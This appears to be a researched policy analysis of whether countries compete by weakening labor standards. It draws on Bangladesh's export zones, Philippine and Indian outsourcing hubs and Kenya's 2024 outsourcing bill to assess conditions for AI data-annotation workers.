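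A government can also write a separate labor code for its zones. *Labour Rights in Special Economic Zones* (Cotula and Mouan, 2021) contrasts Bangladesh, which has done this, with Kenya and Ethiopia, where the national labor law applies both inside and outside the zones. A separate code need not be weaker than the national law, but zone workers don't benefit from improvements to the national law until the legislature amends their code too.

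Even where the law is the same, inspectors may have less power in a zone. In Kenya, the authorities that oversee the zones also promote them and handle investors' dealings with the government. An agency with both jobs has a reason to shield its tenants from inspections, and if the zone is fenced, it may be able to control who enters. The ILO has found problems with the enforcement of safety standards in zones in Kenya and Togo. Such problems don't prove that a government offered weak enforcement as a concession to investors, since inspectors may be just as scarce outside the zones.

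The best-documented restrictions are on organizing. Gopalakrishnan (2007), in a paper for the ILO, found legal limits on forming unions in zones in Bangladesh, Colombia, Namibia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Togo. Eight countries, including India, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Turkey, restricted industrial action in their zones. In other places the law permitted unions, but employers discriminated against members or refused to bargain. The ILO found that unions in the Philippines had similar trouble in factories outside the zones.

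### Bangladesh's two labor laws

Bangladesh passed its first zone law in 1980. By 2016 it had eight export processing zones (EPZs), whose exports of $6.7 billion made up about a fifth of the country's total. In *A Game Changer?*, Nasim, a labor lawyer who served on Bangladesh's Labour Reform Commission, explains that the Bangladesh Labour Act of 2006 covers most formal workers, while the EPZ Labour Act of 2019 covers the more than half a million people in the zones. The 2019 law bars zone workers from forming trade unions. It lets them form workers' welfare associations, but these fall short of the ILO conventions on organizing and bargaining that Bangladesh has ratified.

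In June 2019, workers' delegates filed a complaint against Bangladesh at the ILO, alleging that it had violated those two conventions and a third on labor inspection. The government responded in 2021 with a timetable for reform. It later told the ILO that a committee was working on changes to the zone law, according to The Daily Star's *ILO calls for fast-tracking labour law reforms*. After an uprising removed the prime minister in 2024, an interim government amended the 2006 Act by ordinance. Parliament passed its own version on April 9, 2026, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Questions persist over labour law enforcement, fairness* (2026).

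The 2026 amendment does not cover the zones. It changes the 2006 Act, which does not apply in EPZs or the country's newer "economic zones", according to Chambers' legal guide *Investing In... 2026* (2026). Ten days before the vote, the European Union's *ILO Governing Body, 356th session* (2026) described work on the zone law as still in progress and urged the government to speed it up. *Bangladesh's roadmap is stalling*, published after the vote by the global union federation IndustriALL, reports that zone workers still could not form independent unions.

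The amendment has therefore widened the gap in union rights between the two groups. Outside the zones, the minimum membership for a new union now depends on the size of the workplace: 20 in a factory with up to 300 workers, 40 in one with 301 to 500, and 100 in one with 501 to 1,500. In an ordinary Dhaka clothing factory with 400 workers, 40 of them can apply to register a union, but if the factory were in the Dhaka EPZ, they could get at most a welfare association. The amendment also introduced a right to refuse hazardous tasks, compensation for dismissed workers and a review of minimum wages every three years, but none of its changes applies automatically in the zones.

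Extending the Act to the zones might not change much at first, because workers outside them often don't get what the law promises. IndustriALL reports that union registration should take at most 55 days but has sometimes taken up to two years. The authorities acted on 11 of 42 reported cases of anti-union discrimination and unfair labor practices. Employers are also uneasy about the new law. In The Financial Express' *Businesses, labour leaders seek clarity to avert unrest* (2026), the head of the knitwear exporters' association warns that inconsistencies in it could discourage local and foreign investment. His warning is an argument about competitiveness, although he was partly complaining that the rules were unclear.

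Foreign governments are pushing for changes in the zones. In a February 2026 trade agreement with the United States, Bangladesh promised to fully protect union and bargaining rights, "including in export processing zones", according to the US Trade Representative's *The United States and Bangladesh Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The *Bangladesh – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) bars Bangladesh from weakening its labor laws and requires it to address any past weakening meant to encourage trade or investment. This clause targets the kind of concession that a race to the bottom would produce, but it doesn't establish that Bangladesh made such a concession in response to a rival country.

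The ILO complaint was still open in July 2026, when the labor minister asked the ILO's director-general to settle it early, according to The Daily Star's *Govt seeks early disposal of ILO complaint, cites labour reforms* (2026). That month the ILO's country director praised workers' welfare in the Dhaka zone, according to the state news agency BSS in *ILO country director praises workers' welfare, labour management in Dhaka EPZ* (2026). The praise and the complaint are compatible, since a zone can look after its workers fairly well without letting them form a union.

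In June the government decided to create EPZs in two more districts (Akhi, 2026, *Govt to establish new EPZs in 2 districts*). Privately run EPZs became economic zones in February (BSS, 2026, *Private EPZs now under BEZA as govt repeals 1996 act*). The 2006 Act doesn't apply in economic zones either, so that change alone would not give those workers the right to a union.

Bangladesh set up its zones to attract foreign investors, which fits the idea of a race to the bottom. But its clothing industry's growth also owed a lot to the end of international textile quotas in 2004 and to duty-free access to the European Union. Zone laws can also spread between countries for reasons other than undercutting. Cotula and Mouan mention governments' admiration for China's success, pressure from donors and export markets, and a shared circle of officials and consultants who advise on zones. Two countries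 that ban unions in their zones may therefore be following the same advice rather than competing for factories.

### Whether governments copy each other's cuts

To separate these explanations, researchers need data on many countries over many years. Davies and Vadlamannati used 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 in their study of the race to the bottom, which they published in its final form in 2013. They estimated how strongly a country's labor standards depend on those of other countries. In simplified form, the equation is:

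*S* = *ρ* × *R* + the effects of the country's own circumstances + an error term

*S* is the country's score for labor standards, and *R* is a weighted average of other countries' scores. The country's own circumstances include its income and political system. The coefficient *ρ* (rho) measures how strongly the country reacts to changes in other countries' standards. If *ρ* were 0.5, a country would lower its standards by 5 points when its rivals lowered theirs by an average of 10. The rivals would then react to that cut, and so on. If every country began with a cut of 10 points, each country's total cut would grow to 10/(1 − 0.5), or 20 points. As long as *ρ* is below 1, the cuts get smaller with each round, so the total levels off.

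Davies and Vadlamannati found that *ρ* was positive, and more clearly so for enforcement than for law.

Estimating *ρ* is difficult because two countries, such as Kenya and India, can each react to the other's labor standards. Researchers usually address this by predicting India's standards from its own circumstances, such as its income or politics, and then testing whether the predicted standards affect Kenya's. This works only if those circumstances affect Kenya's standards only through India's. An Indian boom that increased demand for Kenyan exports would violate that assumption.

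Events that affect many countries at once are a bigger problem. Suppose that governments ignore one another completely, but worldwide recessions and recoveries push everyone's standards down and up together, and that these shared swings are as large as the swings specific to each country. Comparing one country with the average of 100 others would still give a *ρ* of about 0.99. The individual swings largely cancel out in the average, which leaves little except the shared ones.

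Researchers can remove worldwide swings by measuring each country against the global average for that year. But this doesn't remove the effects of events limited to some countries, such as a debt crisis in Latin America or a change in the rules for clothing exports. Countries that share such events also tend to compete with each other, so imitation and common shocks are hard to tell apart. Researchers also can't tell from a positive *ρ* whether standards are falling or rising.

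*Racing to the Bottom or Climbing to the Top?* (Mosley and Uno, 2007) examines how foreign investment and trade relate to labor rights within a country, rather than how governments react to one another. It uses data on 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Countries that received more foreign direct investment, in which a company sets up or buys a business abroad, tended to have better collective labor rights, while those that traded more tended to have worse ones.

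One explanation is that a multinational running its own factory brings its employment practices with it, while a company buying from independent suppliers pushes harder for low prices. But investors may also prefer countries that already treat workers well, in which case the investment didn't cause the better rights. The result for trade may also depend on who the customers are, as the California effect suggests.

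Mosley and Uno's results and those of Davies and Vadlamannati can both be right, since governments may make cuts that investors don't care about.

Both also depend on the same kind of score, based on labor rights violations recorded in reports by the US State Department, the ILO and international unions. The score covers the rights to organize, bargain and strike, so it reveals little about pay, hours or safety. It can also penalize openness, because a country with active unions and a free press may generate more reports of abuse than one where people are afraid to complain. If international monitors start looking harder for violations, scores can fall in many countries at once, which would again look like imitation.

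A single national score also hides differences within a country. Bangladesh would need separate scores for its zones and the rest of the country. Broad ratings can miss large changes too. In 2026 the International Trade Union Confederation took Bangladesh off its list of the ten worst countries for workers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, but left it in the lowest rating category despite the new law.

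The cross-country studies make it fairly plausible that governments' labor standards move together, especially in enforcement, but they provide much weaker evidence that competition for work is the reason. Their data also end in 2002, when most of the competition was over factories.

### From factories to data work

Many of the privileges that attract factories to zones would be worth little to a data-work firm. A clothing factory can save money by importing cloth duty-free, but data labeling needs no imported materials and the labels don't pass through customs. In *Export Processing Zones and the Composition of Greenfield FDI*, Davies and Desbordes (2018) tested whether EPZs affect investment differently across sectors, using data on about 130,000 new foreign investment projects from 2003 to 2014. After allowing for differences in size, distance and other factors, they found that countries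 with EPZs attracted more manufacturing projects but no more projects in other sectors.

The same pattern appeared within manufacturing companies, which put 64 percent of their production projects in countries with EPZs, compared with 50 percent of their other projects, such as sales offices and customer support. Davies and Desbordes give the example of a firm with two businesses in India, an auto parts factory that could benefit from a zone and a call center that could not. Davies and Desbordes didn't know when each zone opened, so some countries may have created zones because they already had many factories. But if zones were simply a sign that a country welcomes investors, one would expect countries with zones to attract more call centers too.

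A government that wants data work therefore has fewer useful tax concessions to offer, which might make weaker labor rules more tempting. It could also compete through income tax breaks, cheap offices or better internet connections. Some governments have extended the zone model to office work. Kenya's Special Economic Zones Act of 2015 provides for outsourcing zones, although Cotula and Mouan report that national labor law applies in them.

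Factories are also harder to move than data work. An owner who has installed a production line will accept somewhat stricter rules if starting again elsewhere would cost more. Governments therefore compete hardest before the owner builds the factory, and can tighten their rules a little afterward. Buyers of data work can switch countries between projects, so the evidence from factories probably understates the pressure on countries that host data work.

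AI companies mostly buy data work from vendors, so it is closer to trade than to foreign direct investment. Mosley and Uno's discouraging result for trade is therefore more relevant than their encouraging result for investment. But the trade they measured was largely in goods, so the result applies only loosely to data work.

Tariffs also give importing countries a way to influence labor standards. The United States can offer Bangladesh lower tariffs on clothing in return for union rights in its export processing zones. It can't make the same offer for data labels, because they face no tariff. Data work is also harder to inspect than garment work, because many data workers work at home instead of in a factory.

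The findings on pay and organizing should carry over to AI data work more easily, since they depend on the relationship between employer and worker rather than on the product. An outsourcing firm in Nairobi or Manila could pay more than other local employers and still punish workers who try to form a union. Its wages would therefore be weak evidence about its other labor standards, as wages are in a factory zone.

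A zone can take workers out of ordinary labor law because of where they work, and a data-work platform can do much the same by treating them as self-employed. Bangladesh's 2026 amendment lets people who work through digital platforms join unions but leaves them outside the rest of the Labour Act, while workers in the country's zones have their own labor code but no right to a union.

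## Evidence from outsourcing hubs in the Philippines and India

Call centers and other outsourced office work are a closer guide to data work than clothing factories, because their product is also delivered across borders over a network. The Philippines and India are two of the largest hosts. The Philippine contact center industry alone had 1.68 million workers in June 2026 (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*). Both countries used tax relief to attract the industry, and some Indian states also exempted it from parts of their labor law.

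### An office building as an economic zone

Philippine property developers moved into outsourcing around 2000 and campaigned for government support, according to T.wai's *Transformation of Special Economic Zones (SEZs) in the Philippines*. The government responded by extending special economic zone privileges to offices. The Philippine Economic Zone Authority's *Guidelines on the Registration of Information Technology (IT) Enterprises* (2000) allowed a single building in Metro Manila to qualify if it had 5,000 square meters of floor space, a fast data connection and reliable power. Firms inside could register call centers or data encoding and processing operations. They paid no income tax for four to six years, and could then pay 5 percent of gross income in place of almost all other taxes.

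Suppose an outsourcing firm has revenue of 100 million pesos a year. It spends 60 million on wages, 10 million on other direct costs and 15 million on overheads. Its gross income is 30 million, so it pays 1.5 million under the 5 percent tax. Outside the zones, a large company paid 25 percent of its profit in tax in 2022, which would be 3.75 million on this firm's profit of 15 million. The firm therefore saves 2.25 million pesos by being in a zone. To increase its after-tax profit by the same amount outside the zone, it would have to cut its wage bill by 5 percent.

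On paper, the government offered this without weakening labor law. The zone law, Congress of the Philippines' *Republic Act No. 7916* (1995), keeps the national Labor Code in force inside the zones and entitles workers there to at least the code's pay and conditions. Bangladesh's zones, by contrast, have their own labor law. Still, Gopalakrishnan found that the Philippines restricted industrial action in its zones.

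India also relied on tax relief. Its Software Technology Parks scheme, which began in 1991, let firms that exported software and office services earn export profits tax-free for up to ten years. This tax break ended in 2011.

### Women on the night shift

Many Philippine call centers serve American customers, so their staff work through the night. The Labor Code used to bar women from most night work in industry and commerce, with exceptions for emergencies, managers and cases approved by the labor secretary. Senator Estrada, who backed repeal, called these rules oppressive given the boom in 24-hour call centers, according to a Philippine Senate press release.

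The Philippines' *Republic Act No. 10151* (2011) repealed the ban on night work for women and gave night workers of both sexes new protections. They can get free health checks on request, and employers must provide facilities such as transport home and a place to rest, with exceptions set by the labor department. Workers whom night shifts have made ill can move to a similar day job where practicable. Employers must also consult workers' representatives before introducing night schedules.

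The change gave women access to jobs and gave night workers rights they had not had before. A researcher who recorded only the repeal would miss these gains and count the change as a cut in labor standards made for an industry that can move elsewhere. The value of the new rights depends on enforcement. The minimum penalty is a fine of 30,000 pesos, which is very little for a company with thousands of staff, although a court can also send the responsible officer to prison.

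### The dispute over working from home

A 2021 tax law required firms in economic zones to carry out their registered activity entirely inside the zone. Many outsourcing staff were working at home because of the pandemic, so the Fiscal Incentives Review Board (FIRB), a Cabinet-level body, let firms keep up to 90 percent of their staff at home until March 2022 without losing tax privileges. FIRB (2022) then refused to extend the arrangement, partly because small businesses near the offices depended on outsourcing workers as customers. The finance secretary, Carlos Dominguez, said in FIRB's *IT-BPM firms may choose to adopt WFH arrangements* that firms could keep people at home if they gave up the tax privileges, and that letting them do so while keeping the privileges would be unfair to companies paying the regular rates.

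In June the board allowed firms to keep up to 30 percent of their staff at home, but only until September 12. Days before that deadline, PEZA's acting head, Tereso Panga, warned that firms might leave for countries that allowed hybrid work along with tax incentives (Monzon, 2022). Panga also said workers were demanding flexible arrangements, and that firms could lose skilled people if they refused.

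The FIRB let firms transfer their registration from PEZA to the Board of Investments (BOI), which also grants tax incentives but doesn't require firms to operate inside a zone. Under a September resolution by FIRB (2022), an outsourcing firm could ask PEZA to endorse its transfer, and the BOI would then issue a certificate listing the firm's remaining incentives. After that, all its staff could work from home. The transfer changed little except the legal basis for working from home. PEZA still monitored the firm and administered its incentives, and the firm still had to keep an office in a PEZA building, according to Manila Bulletin's *BOI, PEZA start IT-BPM registration transfer* (2022).

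Firms were slow to transfer from PEZA to BOI. In December, FIRB (2022) noted that only about 40 percent had applied on time and some 640 had not, and extended the deadline by a month. By early January, PEZA had endorsed 452 enterprises with 1,325 projects, according to Manila Bulletin's *PEZA endorses 1,325 IT-BPMs transfer to BOI* (2023). Others preferred to stay with PEZA, hoping it would win them a 30 percent allowance. In February, ABS-CBN News' *Half of IT-BPM locators transferred to BOI from PEZA* (2023) reported that half of around 1,000 firms had moved.

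Later rules made the transfer less necessary. Balina (2025), in *Telecommuting in light of tax incentives*, explains that a November 2024 law lets zone firms have up to half their staff work from home. In 2026 the government raised the limit again because of an energy emergency.

| When | Staff who could work from home without loss of tax privileges |
|---|---|
| Until March 2022 | Up to 90% |
| June to December 2022 | Up to 30% |
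| From September 2022, for firms that moved to the BOI | Up to 100% |
| From November 2024, for firms still in zones | Up to 50% |
| From March 2026, for one year | Up to 90% |

In this tax dispute, firms that kept people at home risked losing their tax privileges, and the government did not offer to relax the rules on pay, hours or dismissal to keep the firms. Balina notes that a 2019 law already required home working to be voluntary and entitled home workers to the same treatment as office staff. In BusinessWorld's *FIRB decision on WFH to create employment, boost IT-BPM sector*, Jack Madrid, the head of the industry association, said that tax incentives were the same at every agency and that he expected flexible work to reduce staff losses, one of the industry's biggest problems. Competition for both investors and workers pushed the government toward flexible work, which many workers wanted.

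Home working also has drawbacks for workers. It is harder to inspect, and colleagues who never meet will have trouble organizing. People Matters' *Philippine labor group claims workers’ struggle led to expanded remote work cap* reports that the BPO Industry Employees Network, a workers' group, nevertheless claimed the 2026 increase as a victory and warned employers not to use return-to-office orders to force people out. The Department of Finance's *FIRB allows temporary WFH for ecozone businesses amid national energy emergency* (2026) explains that the 2026 rule also bars participating firms from reducing their number of employees. A government in a race to the bottom would be removing conditions like this one.

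Some evidence suggests that the two countries were responding to each other. In July 2022 India's commerce ministry allowed firms in its special economic zones to let up to half their staff work from home. It raised the limit to all staff in December, three months after the Philippines opened the same option through the BOI. Panga's warning shows that officials in Manila worried about losing firms to countries with such rules. But both governments were also deciding then what to do with temporary pandemic arrangements, so they might have made similar changes without any rivalry.

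### Lower wages to attract employers to the provinces

The Philippines takes competition for investment into account when setting minimum wages. Regional boards have set the rates since 1989, replacing a single national rate. One stated aim of *Republic Act No. 6727* (Congress of the Philippines, 1989) is to create jobs in the countryside by dispersing industry. Under the criteria reproduced in Supra, the boards are to consider living costs and the needs of workers' families, but also "the need to induce industries to invest in the countryside".

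In July 2026 the daily minimum wage for most workers in Metro Manila rose from 695 to 755 pesos, according to SunStar's *DOLE reminds NCR firms to implement new wage hike* (2026). If a province kept its minimum at 500 pesos, the gap with Manila would widen from 195 pesos a day to 255, and a vendor that pays the minimum could save money by opening its next office there. Regional minimums are designed to allow this competition, though lower living costs in the provinces justify some of the difference. The national legislature could end the competition by returning to a single national minimum, but no legislature can set a common minimum for the Philippines and India.

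The number of outsourcing workers who earn only the minimum wage is disputed. Teerakowitkajorn (2025), in *AI Labor in Asia*, reports that call center and data workers demanded that the head of the national wage commission resign after she dismissed them as "just minimum wage earners". The workers blamed low pay partly on the regional wage boards. *From Inequality to Opportunity*, a policy brief from De La Salle University in Manila, criticizes the wage system for persistent regional gaps and for weak enforcement, which may leave some workers with less than their region's minimum.

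### A union that the law recognized

The best-known attempt to organize a Philippine call center began in 2015, when the American outsourcing firm Alorica took over a competitor, West. West's employees had heard that Alorica paid less, and Bulatlat reports that they held a union meeting in three shifts on their first day under the new owner. They had already drafted a collective agreement to protect their pay and benefits.

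The union's president, Sarah Prestoza, told a Senate committee in January 2026 that Alorica then asked the labor department to dissolve the union, and the department refused. The Philippine labor rights group CTUHR summarizes her testimony in *BPO workers’ Senate testimony exposes union rights violations* (2026). She said the company next dismissed the union's officers, and the department archived their complaints of illegal dismissal. She also said that outsourcing contracts forbid employees to join unions, and that labor inspectors listen to managers without interviewing staff.

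CTUHR supported the union from the beginning, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, the law protected the union's existence but not its leaders' jobs. CTUHR believes the case discouraged other outsourcing workers from organizing. A government that wanted to reassure investors could do so without changing the law, by leaving complaints like these unresolved. However, the department may have been slow or short of staff, and Prestoza's account contains no evidence that officials acted out of fear of losing work to India.

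Unions have since gained a more formal role. On July 16, 2026, a national council of government, employers and unions created a subcommittee on outsourcing. It will discuss bargaining rights, health and safety, and the effects of new technology, according to SunStar's *UNITED BPO welcomes creation of NTIPC BPO subcommittee*. The coalition behind it still wants Congress to pass a "Magna Carta" of rights for outsourcing workers.

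### India's exempt states

India's clearest concession on labor law came from Karnataka, the state whose capital is Bengaluru, which exempted its technology sector from the Standing Orders Act of 1946 in 1999. The Act required employers to put their rules on hours, shifts, leave and dismissal in writing, and it generally applied to workplaces with at least 100 workers, according to Mondaq. A worker with written rules can show that the employer broke them. Nishith Desai Associates' *Exemption from Labour Law on Standing Orders for Technology Sector in Bengaluru* (2024) reports that the state renewed the exemption in June 2024 for another five years. A second legal note on Mondaq explains that outsourcing firms can also use the exemption.

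Since 2014 the state has attached conditions to the exemption. Firms must have a committee on sexual harassment and a grievance committee with equal numbers of managers and employees, Deccan Herald reports. According to Deloitte, they must also notify the authorities of dismissals and other disciplinary action. A grievance committee could help an individual worker more than a written rulebook would, but the law firm Fox Mandal notes doubts about whether firms comply, particularly with the duty to report disciplinary action.

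Unions opposed the exemption when Karnataka renewed it in 2019, according to Elets News Network's *Karnataka govt exempts IT/ITeS sector from Industrial Employment Act; trade unions oppose* (2019). In 2023 the state's labor minister suggested that the exemption might end, according to India Briefing, which says Bengaluru's knowledge-based companies employ about 1.5 million people. Unions protested again before the 2024 renewal, and the Karnataka State IT/ITeS Employees Union went to court. The 2024 renewal resembles the regulatory chill described earlier, in which competition keeps lax rules in place, although the state may also have been responding to employers who had no intention of leaving.

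Telangana, whose capital, Hyderabad, is a rival technology hub, renewed exemptions for its IT and outsourcing firms at about the same time, according to Deloitte's *Social Security Newsletter*. Its exemptions were from a different law, the state's Shops and Establishments Act. The similar dates don't prove that either state copied the other, since both were renewing exemptions they had granted earlier. The evidence would be stronger if a state granted a new exemption soon after its rival did, or if officials cited the rival's rules as their reason.

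Three neighboring Indian states that compete for many of the same technology firms considered or approved longer working days within weeks of one another in mid-2025. Karnataka had already considered a proposal in 2024 that the IT employees' union said would allow 14-hour days, and in June 2025 it discussed days of up to 12 hours including overtime. That same month, Andhra Pradesh's cabinet approved a ten-hour day. In July, Telangana allowed ten-hour days in commercial establishments but kept a weekly limit of 48 hours. Copying is a plausible explanation, but Indian states were also under general pressure to make their rules friendlier to business.

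National law has since replaced many of the labor laws from which states had exempted firms. India's four labor codes took effect in November 2025, and Karnataka's 2024 notice provided that the new Industrial Relations Code would then apply to its IT and outsourcing firms. Under that notice, a Bengaluru company with 2,000 workers has lost its exemption and needs standing orders. But the code requires them only for companies with at least 300 workers, so a company with 200 still doesn't need them, although the old Act would have covered it without the exemption. A national code can therefore stop states from undercutting one another while setting a lower common standard than before.

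### How the jobs compare with others nearby

Outsourcing jobs pay well by local standards. *Offshoring and Working Conditions in Remote Work* (Messenger and Ghosheh 2010), an ILO study of four countries, reported that Philippine outsourcing workers earned 53 percent more than people of the same age in other industries. Indian outsourcing workers earned nearly twice the average in other sectors. These comparisons overstate what workers gain by taking these jobs, because outsourcing firms recruit educated English speakers who would earn more than average elsewhere too. Some of the difference also compensates for working at night.

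An experiment in India gives better evidence of how people value the jobs. For *Do Labor Market Opportunities Affect Young Women's Work and Family Decisions?* (2012), Jensen arranged for recruiters to visit randomly selected villages for three years and help young women get outsourcing work. Women in those villages were 5 to 6 percentage points less likely than women in the other villages to marry or have a child during that time, and more likely to take jobs or continue their education. Because the villages were selected randomly, differences in education or ambition can't easily explain the result. It shows that the jobs were better than the women's alternatives, which were often very limited in rural India, but it reveals little about how good the jobs were.

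*The Global Call Center Report* (Holman, Batt and Holtgrewe, 2007) surveyed about 2,500 call centers in 17 countries. Annual turnover averaged 20 percent and was highest in India, at about 40 percent, which implies that a typical job there lasted around two and a half years. Indian centers also monitored their staff closely and gave them little discretion over their work. High turnover can reflect bad jobs, but in a growing industry it can also mean that experienced workers are getting better offers.

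The evidence on health is more worrying but harder to compare. Teerakowitkajorn cites *Labor in the Shadows*, a 2025 study by Disha Verma, in which a content moderator in Hyderabad compared going to work to entering a "torture chamber". Workers in Manila described nightmares, breakdowns and suicide attempts. These accounts can't show how outsourcing in general affects health, because they have no comparison group and moderators see far worse material than most call center staff.

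Some conditions improved as the industry matured. Filipino night workers gained legal protections in 2011, and many outsourcing staff can now work partly from home. The industry still grew, from 1.44 million full-time employees in 2021 by its own count to about 1.8 million in early 2026 by CTUHR's, which suggests that new protections don't always drive work away. The right to organize improved much less, and Karnataka kept its exemption for a quarter of a century. Workers gained most where employers struggled to keep them, and that advantage may not last. In June 2026, CTUHR's *BPO company's layoffs, rights violations should be probed* (2026) backed calls to investigate job cuts affecting more than 1,500 people at the outsourcing firm TTEC.

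### Where annotation workers stand

An annotation worker employed by an outsourcing firm has much the same legal position as a call center agent. In the Philippines, the Labor Code covers her, and PEZA's list of eligible activities is broad enough that her employer could probably claim zone tax privileges. In Bengaluru, an annotation firm could use Karnataka's exemption on the same terms as a call center. Established outsourcing firms are moving further into the annotation market. The Canadian company Telus plans to expand its AI-related services in the Philippines, though it has not announced an amount or a date, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Telus to deepen PH investment in AI services, software engineering* (2026).

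Employees of annotation firms may have better hours than call center agents, because labeling doesn't have to be done during American business hours. Context interviewed a woman with a master's degree in a small town in Kerala who earned about $220 a month at a local annotation firm, working from nine to five with no night shifts. Indian vendors typically paid $200 to $300 a month in 2023. One vendor's founder said that firms like his open in small towns because costs are lower there. He considered the pay very good for a village, where women have few other opportunities.

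Workers on a payroll may still be unable to use their rights. Verma found that firms gave data workers vague titles such as "process executive" or "partner", and that layers of subcontractors made it hard to tell who was responsible for the workers. Confidentiality agreements also discouraged people from speaking out. A worker may have legal protection but not know which company to bring a claim against.

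Context reported estimates that about 50,000 Indian annotators freelanced on platforms, while 20,000 worked full-time for vendors. One freelancer, an engineering graduate in Salem, worked at night because American clients posted more tasks then, and said that clients might approve only two of every ten tasks he completed. India's new Code on Social Security recognizes platform workers and provides for platforms to contribute to their benefits, but it doesn't make them employees with a right to the minimum wage. Filipinos who work through sites such as Remotasks or Upwork likewise have trouble claiming the protections of the Philippine Labor Code if the law treats them as self-employed.

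The protections call center workers have gained therefore cover only some of the annotation workforce. A buyer can also move a project from an office in Manila to freelancers in the next province, who lack most of those protections under existing law.

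## Kenya's attempt to keep outsourced data work

The Philippines and India competed for office work mainly through tax relief, rules on working from home and exemptions that some Indian states had granted years earlier. In late 2024, Kenya's government instead backed a change to employment law. Workers had sued Meta and its Nairobi vendor, Sama, and President William Ruto claimed the dispute had nearly driven Sama to Uganda. The bill was still before parliament in July 2026, and by November Sama was in liquidation.

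### The moderators' lawsuits

Kenya is the main African destination for digital work that foreign technology companies outsource, according to *Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2024), a TIME article. In 2022, TIME reported that Sama recruited young people from across Africa to moderate Facebook posts, and that some thought they were taking call center jobs. They watched videos of rapes, murders and war crimes for as little as $1.50 an hour. TIME also reported that many developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and that some lost their jobs after asking for better conditions and planning a strike.

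Two lawsuits against Meta and Sama followed, alleging human trafficking, discrimination, unfair dismissal and deliberate harm to the workers' mental health, among other things. Both companies deny the allegations. The lawsuits concern social media moderation, which is not in itself AI data work, but Sama sold both services. An annotation worker who wanted to sue a buyer would face the same legal obstacle, because her contract is with the vendor.

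Meta argued that it was not the moderators' direct employer and that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. The moderators replied that Meta had in effect supervised the work, set its terms, and designed and managed the software. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed both cases to proceed, but it decided only that the workers could sue Meta in Kenya. They still had to prove at trial that Meta was responsible for what happened in Sama's offices.

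Even so, after the ruling, companies that buy data work in Kenya could no longer assume that a contract with a local vendor would keep them out of Kenyan courts.

### Ruto's warning about Uganda

On December 9, 2024, Ruto told a town hall meeting in Nairobi that he was about to sign a bill to protect outsourcing companies. According to Perrigo, he promised them that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". He said Sama had planned to move to Uganda "because many of us were giving them trouble". He wanted Kenya to attract outsourcing firms as India and the Philippines do.

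The bill's sponsor, Senate majority leader Aaron Cheruiyot, made a similar argument. He wrote that the change would help unemployed young people by making Kenya more attractive to business, without weakening workers' protections. He also wrote that "industry players" had asked for the change, but didn't name them. Meta said it had not lobbied for it. *Outrage over proposed law to gag tech workers* (Kihaki, 2024) quotes Cheruiyot as saying that the trade ministry had gathered proposals from various industries under a program for "global competitiveness".

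Governments rarely admit this motive so openly. Researchers have to infer it from the timing of laws in Bangladesh and the Indian states, but Ruto named the firm he feared losing and the country it might move to. In terms of the two-country game, he believed that many jobs would move.

Ruto may have been wrong, because a firm that wants a new law has good reason to threaten to leave whether or not it intends to. He also did not claim that Uganda had weakened its laws to attract Sama, so Kenya may have been responding to pressure from a company rather than to another government. Domestic politics also mattered. Odanga Madung, a technology analyst in Nairobi, told Perrigo that Ruto had campaigned on economic transformation and that the court cases were getting in his way.

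Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, rejected the idea that Kenya had to choose between jobs and protections. She wanted more jobs for young people, but not exploitative ones. She wanted the law updated for platform work, but thought this bill protected outsourcing firms and technology companies at the workers' expense.

### Two bills with the same name

Kenya's parliament received two bills titled the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill in November 2024, and only the Senate's covers outsourcing. Ruto signed the other one two days after the meeting.

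| | National Assembly Bill 49 | Senate Bill 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Banking, microfinance, product standards, special economic zones | Foreign investment, employment, workplace safety, housing, counterfeit goods |
| Includes the outsourcing clause | No | Yes |
| Progress | Signed December 11, 2024 | Passed the Senate in August 2025; still in the National Assembly in July 2026 |

The signed bill took effect on December 27, 2024, according to EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025). The trade ministry had given notice of a Business Laws bill for the National Assembly that autumn. The bill's aims included stronger exports and better-organized incentives for manufacturers (Ministry of Investments, Trade and Industry, 2024).

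The two bills are easy to confuse. When the National Assembly debated the Senate bill in June 2026, one member praised it for giving the central bank more power over lenders, which the other law covers. A week later, Kipruto (2026), in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*, also described the Senate bill as mainly about banking, microfinance and industrial regulation. Readers who see that Kenya enacted the Business Laws (Amendment) Act in 2024 could wrongly conclude that the outsourcing clause has been in force since then.

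### What the outsourcing clause does

Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024) reproduces the Senate bill as Cheruiyot introduced it. Clause 10 expands the definition of an employee to include people who work remotely or on site "within a business process outsourcing arrangement". It defines an employer as a person who has entered into a contract of service with the worker, along with that person's agents and managers.

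Clause 11 requires outsourcing firms to provide the tools that workers need, even if another company owns those tools. It also makes the firms "responsible for any claim raised by an employee" in relation to the contract, and they can't defend themselves by arguing that someone else benefited from the work. Clause 12 extends the workplace safety law to remote locations, which would include a labeler's home.

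Suppose a Nairobi vendor unfairly dismisses a woman who labels images for Meta. If she sued, the vendor couldn't avoid liability under the clause by arguing that Meta benefited from her work. This would be a gain for workers, because vendors and buyers can otherwise blame each other. But the clause makes only the vendor responsible. Meta hasn't signed an employment contract with her, so it could argue that it is not an employer under the bill.

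This explains why people describe the same clause so differently. In allAfrica's *Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers* (2026), Kimani Ichung'wah, the National Assembly's majority leader, says the clause updates the law for remote workers. Kihaki describes it as an attempt to stop workers from suing technology companies. Perrigo writes that the text explicitly prevents workers from drawing clients into lawsuits against their contractors.

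That last description is too strong for the bill as introduced, which does not expressly ban suing a client. A judge could infer that parliament meant to allow claims about employment contracts only against the vendor, or might decide that a client who directed the work closely had also become an employer, because Kenyan law recognizes implied contracts of service. The clause would make a claim against the client harder to win, but how much harder would depend on the courts.

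It would probably have little effect on the moderators' lawsuits. Mutemi expects them to continue whatever happens to employment law, because they rest on rights in Kenya's constitution. Workers who later bring ordinary claims about overtime or dismissal have the most to lose.

Ruto had promised to protect outsourcing companies from lawsuits, but the clause would confirm that they are responsible for their workers' claims and remove one of their defenses. Any protection would go to the companies' clients.

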